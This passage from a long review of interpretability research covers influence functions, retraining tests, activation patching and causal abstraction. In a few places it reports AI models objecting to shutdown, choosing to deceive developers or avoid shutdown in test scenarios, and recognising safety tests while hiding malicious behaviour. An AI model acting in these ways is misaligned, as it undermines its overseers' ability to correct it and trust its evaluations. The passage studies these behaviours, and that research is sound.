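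In five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. The correlation between influence estimates and the proximal Bregman response function ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Each comparison used only 20 deletions, and removing one random digit probably changes such a network very little, so the low figures are noisy. Bae and colleagues argue that estimating the proximal Bregman response function is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suited to explaining where a behaviour came from, because that depends on the original training run.

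*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023), by Anthropic researchers and their co-authors, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper looked for the sources of a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

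The Hal passage is a plausible source, but the evidence for it is indirect. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function rather than by retraining the model. They searched only part of the training text, and their calculations used the pretrained model, although the assistant had been trained further. They also expected the method to miss some important changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

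### Checking the estimates by retraining

The direct test is to remove training data, retrain the model and see what changes. Retraining after each of thousands of single deletions would take too much compute, so researchers usually remove random groups of examples. For each group, they add up the examples' estimated influences to predict how removing the group will change the loss on a test example, then retrain without the group and measure the change. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes over many groups, and a score of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly.

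The best methods have improved greatly on this test. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates backwards through every training step instead of assuming that training had reached a minimum. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight. With 1% of the data removed, the method scored 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Older methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

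Each test example needs its own backward calculation, which costs three to five times as much as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to cover 500 test examples with 100 such calculations:

| Model and method | 1% of data removed | 5% of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 500 calculations | 0.91 | 0.78 |
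| Image classifier, 100 calculations | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Small language model, 500 calculations | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Small language model, 100 calculations | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Both teams fixed the random starting values and the order of the data, so the scores apply to one training run. The language models were only fine-tuned, on just 2,048 examples in the 2026 study, whereas a behaviour such as objecting to shutdown may come from pretraining. Removing data at random is also a fairly easy test. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, removing 1% of the data leaves nearly all the copies in place. Removing every copy may have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

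### Which part of an example mattered?

Even a perfect influence score measures only the effect of a whole training example. Removing a positive film review removes both its sentiment and its topic, so the score cannot show which of them affected the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that an example may score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the one under study.

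To test this, they trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained others on the same text with one property filtered out, such as sentences containing reflexives like "himself". For test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they checked whether the ten most influential training sentences had the property. With the best method, up to 86% of those sentences had it when the property was a construction such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives and at most 35% for facts.

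The low figures do not prove that the method failed. Some of the other sentences were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "the boy hurt himself", and the model may well have learned from both. For facts, the rule for counting matches was also stricter than the rule for filtering. A sentence counted as a match for "Paris is the capital of France" only if it mentioned both places, but the researchers had often filtered out sentences that mentioned just one.

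A keyword search found reflexives with 100% accuracy on this test without using any information about the model, so a high score does not prove that a method works either. A method can find sentences with the right property without measuring their effect on the model. Measuring that effect would take another round of retraining, without the sentences that the method ranked highest.

### Changing the training data on purpose

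Researchers who suspect a particular cause can change the training data instead of estimating its influence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The held-out scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents in the added text about AI.

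| Training text | Misaligned choices, main scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate, but this does not show that negative portrayals had raised it, because the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines. Comparing the last two rows is more informative. The two sets of added documents were nearly equal in number, described AI systems in the same scenarios, and differed mainly in which action the AI took. The gap between 51% and 9% is therefore good evidence that the portrayed behaviour affected the rate. The gap on held-out scenarios suggests that the models did more than memorise answers.

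The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised misaligned choices by only 6 points on the main scenarios and had no effect on the held-out ones. After all the models had the same further training, the one with added misaligned examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. The benefit of good examples lasted. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The error bars show variation across prompt wordings, not across training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training.

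### A cause in the past and a mechanism in the present

The experiment by Tice and colleagues identifies a cause of the models' behaviour in their training data, but it does not show how the trained models choose an action. The added documents may have taught the models to expect AI assistants to behave well, or just to prefer the answer that sounds more cooperative. These would involve different computations and might lead to different behaviour when a harmful action sounds cooperative.

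In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, whose mechanism researchers already know much about. Induction heads are parts of attention layers that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the probability of B when A appears again. The researchers located these heads in small Pythia models by measuring how each head behaves, then estimated which training examples had helped to form them. Many of the highest-ranked examples were repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX code.

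They then retrained the models to check. Deleting the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads' emergence, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting the same number of random examples had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all the models. The influential examples therefore mainly affected when the heads formed, and the heads would apparently have formed from ordinary text anyway.

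Someone who knew only that XML was influential might guess that the models had learned something about repetition, but could not deduce which heads do the copying. The method needs that information before it can start. Identifying the heads would not reveal which data formed them either, since the same kind of head can form from different data. Similarly, the filing-cabinet experiment showed which training caused the needless refusals, but not which activations produce them.

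*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tries to connect explanations of refusal based on training data with those based on the model's internal features. It fits a simple formula that predicts refusal from selected SAE features, then estimates how each fine-tuning example shifts that formula. This could link a training example to a feature, but because the formula is fitted to correlations, the model may not use that feature to refuse.

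## What does changing a model's internals prove?

Researchers have to experiment on the trained model to find the activations that produce a refusal, and they most often use activation patching. They also use such experiments to confirm what probes, SAEs and transcoders suggest, so a flaw in the experiments can mislead anyone who uses those tools.

### Patching step by step

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes this one with "Mary", the indirect object. A patching experiment on it has five steps:

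1. Run the model on this prompt and record its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one internal value with its value from the clean run.
4. Measure a score. The usual choice here is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". A difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John".
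5. Divide the change in the score by the gap between the two ordinary runs:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and copying one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the corrupted score to −1.4. The normalised effect is 2.1/7 = 0.3, so this component closes 30% of the gap. An effect of 0 means the copied value made no difference, and 1 means it restored the clean score.

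Patching finds only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. For example, a component that detects that a name should come next has the same output in both runs, so copying that output changes nothing, even though the model needs the component.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The example above restores the clean answer in a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back, given everything else in that run. Researchers can also copy a corrupted value into the clean run and check whether the model still gives the clean answer, which tests whether the component was necessary in that run.

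The two tests, restoring a component and breaking it, can give different results. Suppose two components both signal "Mary" and later layers need only one of the signals. Restoring either component brings the answer back, but breaking only one doesn't change the answer. If later layers need both signals, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but breaking either one destroys it. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could miss both components.

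Ablation removes a component's contribution to break a behaviour. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. Resample ablation copies a value from another prompt, so it is the same as patching used to break a behaviour. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on a component's average output.

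The choice of ablation method also affects which behaviour the experiment tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the prompts. If every prompt calls for a name, the model keeps the information that a name comes next, and the experiment tests only how it selects between names. Zero ablation removes that information, so it also tests how the model determines that a name comes next.

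### The indirect-object circuit

Each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in parallel. Wang and colleagues used a technique they called path patching to find the heads that determine which name the model outputs, working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the final scores with values from prompts containing three unrelated names. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found.

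The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, three of which perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

When the researchers replaced all the attention heads outside the circuit with their averages, the mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the model's performance on this measure.

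Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the general algorithm, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. The circuit also leaves out what the MLPs do, and removing all of them after the first makes the model fail the task.

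### Gradients as cheap interventions

Patching thousands of components one at a time takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward calculation, which gives the slope of the score with respect to every activation. For a single number, the estimate is

estimated effect = (clean value − corrupted value) × slope

If a neuron's value is 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and the slope in the corrupted run is 0.4, the estimated effect is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. For a component with many numbers, researchers add up the estimates for each number.

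The estimate is exact only if the score changes in a straight line between the two values. Suppose the score is ReLU(a − 1), and patching would raise a from 0.5 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0.5 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. To catch such errors, researchers can patch the components with the largest estimated effects, along with a sample of those with small ones.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used slopes to read activations. Their Jacobian lens starts from the effect that a small change at one layer would have on the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

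J = average of ∂(final-layer activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens is based on the causal effects of small changes, averaged over many contexts, so a word on the list may have no influence on the current answer. If an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, that word could be missing from the list. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also relates the lens mathematically to the best linear predictor of the model's outputs. How much the two differ depends on non-linearity and on how the activations are distributed. A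 readout built from causal effects can therefore be close to one fitted to correlations.

In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", suggesting that the model had recognised the test. When they removed those representations, malicious behaviour that had been hidden sometimes appeared. This change in behaviour is better evidence that the representations mattered than the words' appearance in the lens's output.

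The averaging also has practical problems. Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their revised version groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and learns a weight for each. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts.

### The right answer by an unused path

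Copying a whole component's output may change several concepts at once, so researchers often patch along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce the expected answer through a path the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

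output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network returns its input using only h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take another input, x′, and patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines the two unused units. The activation's component along v is x/√2 in the original run and x′/√2 in the other. Patching adds the difference along v:

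h = (x, 0, x) + ((x′ − x)/√2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

If x is 1 and x′ is 5, the patch changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. Patching h₃ alone would give the same output. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that v carries the input, but the patch actually used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search for a direction that would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They searched both the running total after layer 8 and the hidden activations of that layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little.

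| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, but copying one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. The MLP has 3,072 hidden dimensions, and at least 2,304 of them have no effect on its output. A search can therefore easily find a direction that varies with the names but doesn't affect the output, and combine it with one that affects the answer but normally stays constant.

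Two checks expose the problem here. One is to patch the whole component and see whether that has any effect. The other is to remove the part of the direction that the next weights ignore and patch again. In this case, removing that part reduced the effect by more than two-thirds, so most of the effect depended on variation that those weights ignore.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about how a network spreads information over several units. They also applied the second check to h₃, the unit that the toy network really uses. The part of h₃'s direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, they calculate that patching along this part gives an output of 1.8, whereas patching h₃ gives 5, so by this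 test the correct explanation would also be an illusion.

The result of 1.8 depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the output exactly 5. But the misleading direction also passes this check, because only one direction can affect a single output and both candidates reduce to it. In this toy network, then, the check can't distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Rotating the network's hidden coordinates makes the misleading direction take over the role of h₃. They consider the GPT-2 case different because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with other parts of the model.

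Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find anything because their own work on another model had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues argue that circuits often divide a signal among several components, so a component that consistently removes half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

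Much of this dispute is about what a successful patch shows. The DAS direction does influence the model, which shows how someone could control it. The evidence that this MLP normally gives the model information about which name came first is much weaker, mainly because copying the whole MLP activation moved the answer the wrong way.

### Activations the model never produces

The misleading patch in the toy network set h₂ to 2, but h₂ is 0 for every input. Patching often creates states that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's activations have two coordinates and always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. They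 also measured how far three common methods, including DAS and SAE reconstruction, move language models' activations away from normal.

An abnormal state does not necessarily invalidate an experiment. Even the correct patch in the toy network produces (1, 0, 5), a state that no input would cause, because h₁ and h₃ are normally equal. This is harmless because nothing depends on h₁. Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal states "pernicious" only if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes in behaviour that the experiment does not detect.

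Researchers often check how far an altered activation is from normal ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the altered activations in a Gemma 3 model had a similarity above 0.99 to the originals. Patching the main position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next token as a control recovered −1.4%, even though both activations had moved about equally far. This is good evidence that the effect was not just general disruption, but it can't rule out a hidden pathway at the main position.

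Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such checks can detect hidden pathways by planting some in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Those interventions tended to stay closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

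A better check is to restrict activity in later layers. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every neuron they monitored in those layers within the range seen in normal runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer weakened, the intervention had relied on abnormal activity. This check detected interventions that succeeded through the planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron's value was normal and only the combination was unusual.

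DAS was especially likely to use these pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. DAS searches for whatever changes the answer, and its usual objective doesn't favour the route the model normally takes. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

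The results on unmodified models are more reassuring, since at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception was a test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the main direction of variation, 49 of the 154 remaining successes looked suspicious. These figures probably miss some cases, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted successes that kept each neuron in range. The tasks were also simple, so hidden pathways could be more common on more complex ones.

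### Backups and duplicate causes

Interventions can also miss real causes. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. A researcher who had run only this ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which some attention heads become more important after others are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it across model sizes and families, though the remaining heads usually made up for only part of the loss.

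Researchers can detect a backup by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the head contributes to the final scores while later components stay at their original values. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5. Later components must have made up the other 1.5, and freezing them would reveal the full drop.

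A backup component contributes little until the main component fails. In overdetermination, by contrast, several causes act at the same time and each is enough to produce the outcome. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that standard interventions systematically miss such causes, because removing any one of them leaves the outcome unchanged. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds one will get a perfect faithfulness score and may never look for the other.

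Wang and colleagues test whether a circuit is complete by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing what remains. In their example, a model has two circuits that can each produce the right answer, but the explanation includes only the first. Removing that circuit leaves nothing of the explanation, while the model still answers correctly. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test them all. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads revealed no large gap between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst subset found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete in some way that the researchers could not explain.

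Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have led to an even less complete one. A smaller version without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the full circuit differed from it by 0.46.

Mueller describes a related problem with chains of causes. A component can affect an intermediate feature that affects the answer, yet have no effect on the answer itself. Similarly, a hiker who ducks a rolling boulder ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. In a small Pythia model, earlier researchers had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit did not show what produced it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final answer, and found a chain from features for particular numbers to features for number sequences and then to features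 for increasing sequences.

### When an average hides two mechanisms

Suppose a model answers half the prompts through one route and the other half through another. Removing either route lowers the average score by 50%. The average drop would be the same if both routes contributed half the score on every prompt. Scores on individual prompts distinguish the two cases, because removing a route lowers each score by either 0% or 100% in the first case and by 50% in the second.

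The numbered lists are a real example of mixed mechanisms. Mueller reports that two mechanisms produced what had looked like one behaviour: a general one that finds the next item and another that copies elements from earlier lists.

The indirect-object circuit's 87% is also an average. Miller and colleagues found that its score varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of up to 50 percentage points. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can become this extreme because they are calculated by dividing by the full model's logit difference, which is sometimes close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that poor scores on these prompts do not indicate major defects in a circuit. Researchers should therefore check the raw differences before concluding that the model uses another mechanism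 on the outliers.

Another check is to find a circuit on one version of a task and test it on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this with several methods, including edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of connections between components. On the same version of the task used to find them, 17 of 59 EAP circuits scored below 0.3, where 1 would match the full model. Four scored no better than a fully ablated model. If such a circuit fails on another version, that is weak evidence that the model's mechanism has changed, because the circuit did not explain the first version either.

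### How much the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the circuit's score substantially. With the combination of methods that best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. Copying values from other prompts gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating at every token position lowered scores further.

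A circuit's score can even depend on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

A circuit can score above 100% of the full model's performance when it omits components that push against the answer, so such a score does not make the circuit a better explanation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's.

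Which circuit is correct can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. In one of them, one connection carried only information about token positions, which was the same for every input. The connection counted as necessary under zero ablation, which destroyed this information, but as irrelevant under resampling, which replaced it with an identical copy. Three automatic discovery methods used resampling but were compared with a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. With a matching reference, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

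Researchers can report results under several ablations, as the software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) does. This shows how robust a conclusion is, but they still have to decide which version of the task they want to study.

Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits in the wrong order. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size from four automatic methods on four language-model tasks. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its probabilities matched the full model's, then measured how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, mainly by counting matching answers. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

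Some disagreement is expected, because a circuit can match the probabilities well and still get the top answer wrong. The second measure also relies on resampling, so it isn't a neutral standard. In a separate test on deliberately edited circuits, the score misranked only 4.4–7.8% of pairs under resampling, and the average loss in performance was 1.2–4.0 percentage points.

These explanations can't account for the results with zero ablation. On a task about completing a range of years, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the edited pairs, compared with 4.4% under resampling. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher did 25.5 points worse on average. Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the altered environment in which the circuit operates. When they restored selected signals from the full model in 100 persistent misrankings, the order reversed in 96. Because they chose both the cases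 and the signals, this shows that the environment can cause misranking, but not how often it does.

### What current benchmarks measure

Automatic methods find circuits that perform much better than chance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 discovered circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on a benchmark with four tasks and five models. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which connections to keep were best at finding circuits. DAS was best at locating particular variables, while SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

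*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further improvements in a competition based on the same benchmark. Combining several methods improved circuit discovery, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

The benchmark scores circuits by their faithfulness at a range of sizes, so the scores still depend on how the test replaces the rest of the model. For variables, it tests whether an intervention changes the model's behaviour as expected. DAS has an advantage over SAEs here because it trains directly on that kind of result. Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that DAS can succeed without finding the model's usual mechanism. Its high score is therefore stronger evidence that it finds directions that can control a variable than that the model normally uses those directions.

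## Can causal experiments single out one explanation?

Researchers have to give DAS an algorithm to look for, such as one that uses the order of the names to find the indirect object. A high score supports that algorithm only if a wrong one would have scored lower. Several groups have checked this by trying rival algorithms, untrained networks, and networks small enough that researchers can list every possible explanation.

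### Swapping one step of an algorithm

In causal abstraction, a simple algorithm describes a network if the two respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory partly to guard against "just-so" stories, which are plausible algorithms unconnected to what the model computes.

A common test case gives the network four items, a, b, c and d, and asks whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether a = b and whether c = d, then compares the two results.

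An interchange intervention sets one of these variables to the value it would have on another input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the base input (1, 1, 0, 5), for which "a = b" is True and "c = d" is False, so the answer is False. On a second input, (4, 0, 2, 2), "a = b" is False. Putting that value into the first calculation makes both variables False, so the algorithm predicts True. If some part of the network holds "a = b", copying that part's activation from the second run into the first should make the network answer True too. Copying only the network's final answer would not pass this test, because the network normally answers False on both inputs.

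A small network adapted from an example by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, passes it. The first layer has four units:

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d), ReLU(d − c)

The first two add up to the distance between a and b, which we can call p, and the other two add up to the distance between c and d, or q. The later layers compute

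output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and an output of zero means True. On the base input the four units are (0, 0, 0, 5), which gives 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, or False. On the second input they are (4, 0, 0, 0), which gives 0.04, also False. Copying the first two units from the second run into the first produces (4, 0, 0, 5). Now p is 4 and q is 5, so the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 8.91, the output is zero and the network answers True. The first two units therefore behave like the variable "a = b".

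Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the two answers are equally common, guessing scores 50%. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use this score to measure how closely an algorithm describes a network. Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for this kind of graded measure of faithfulness.

### Learning where a network stores a variable

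Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose two neurons hold (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, where u and v are the variables of interest. Copying the first neuron's value from another run changes both u and v. To change u alone, we have to copy the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two neurons.

DAS learns such directions by trial and error. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer and a number of directions, k. The method starts with k random perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of a matrix R, and repeats three steps while the network's own weights stay fixed:

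1. Take a base input and a second input, and replace the base activation with h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_second − h_base). This copies the components along the k directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them alone.
2. Run the rest of the network and compare its answer with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap.
3. Adjust R slightly to make the predicted answer more likely.

The researcher then measures interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, uses this form of the method. For the equality task, Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier researchers could not match the two-step algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but could match it after rotating a layer's activations.

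### Why any network can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction allows activations to be re-expressed not only by rotation but also by reversible maps that bend and stretch them. The researcher applies the map, swaps some of the new coordinates and maps the result back.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem has five conditions:

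- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
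- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

These conditions are all plausible. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one, if we ignore rounding.

The proof works because the map can do the algorithm's computation. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can give every input a code number and write that number in every coordinate. For example, the code could be 0.31 for (1, 1, 0, 5) and 0.84 for (4, 0, 2, 2). One coordinate stands for "a = b", another for "c = d", and a third is spare. The map writes the first input as (0.31, 0.31, 0.31), and replacing the first coordinate with the second input's code gives (0.84, 0.31, 0.31).

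No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can send it anywhere. The mixture also determines which two inputs went into the swap and which variable changed, and these determine the algorithm's answer, True. The map can therefore send the mixture back to an activation that makes the network output True. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Small changes to this activation leave the output the same, so there are infinitely many that work, and the map can send each mixture to a different one.

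The network never compares a with b during this procedure. We could repeat the procedure for a quite different algorithm and still get a perfect score.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades earlier. They argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, many people presumed that requiring the right causal relations would block this argument. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that causal requirements are not enough without some limit on the mapping.

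### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but a researcher with limited data might never find it. They therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on new examples.

The experiment tested whether Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters implement a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and uses it to choose the answer. The maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the model can. Tests on random networks also showed that label scores for SAEs can be misleading, but here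 the misleading score came from an intervention.

The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers had a nearly perfect score throughout, even before training began, while maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The complexity of the map needed for a high score therefore showed a change during training that the best score alone did not. Training seems to put the variable into a form that can be found with a simple map.

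Sutter and colleagues could not always learn a map that worked. On the equality task, they also tried an algorithm that stores a complete copy of the first item and does everything else in one step. Even their complex maps scored about 50% on new examples. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those same examples, so it had probably memorised them. In practice, a researcher using one kind of map will not be able to fit every algorithm, but the maps could fit enough wrong algorithms to make a high score weak evidence.

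### Do limits on the map help?

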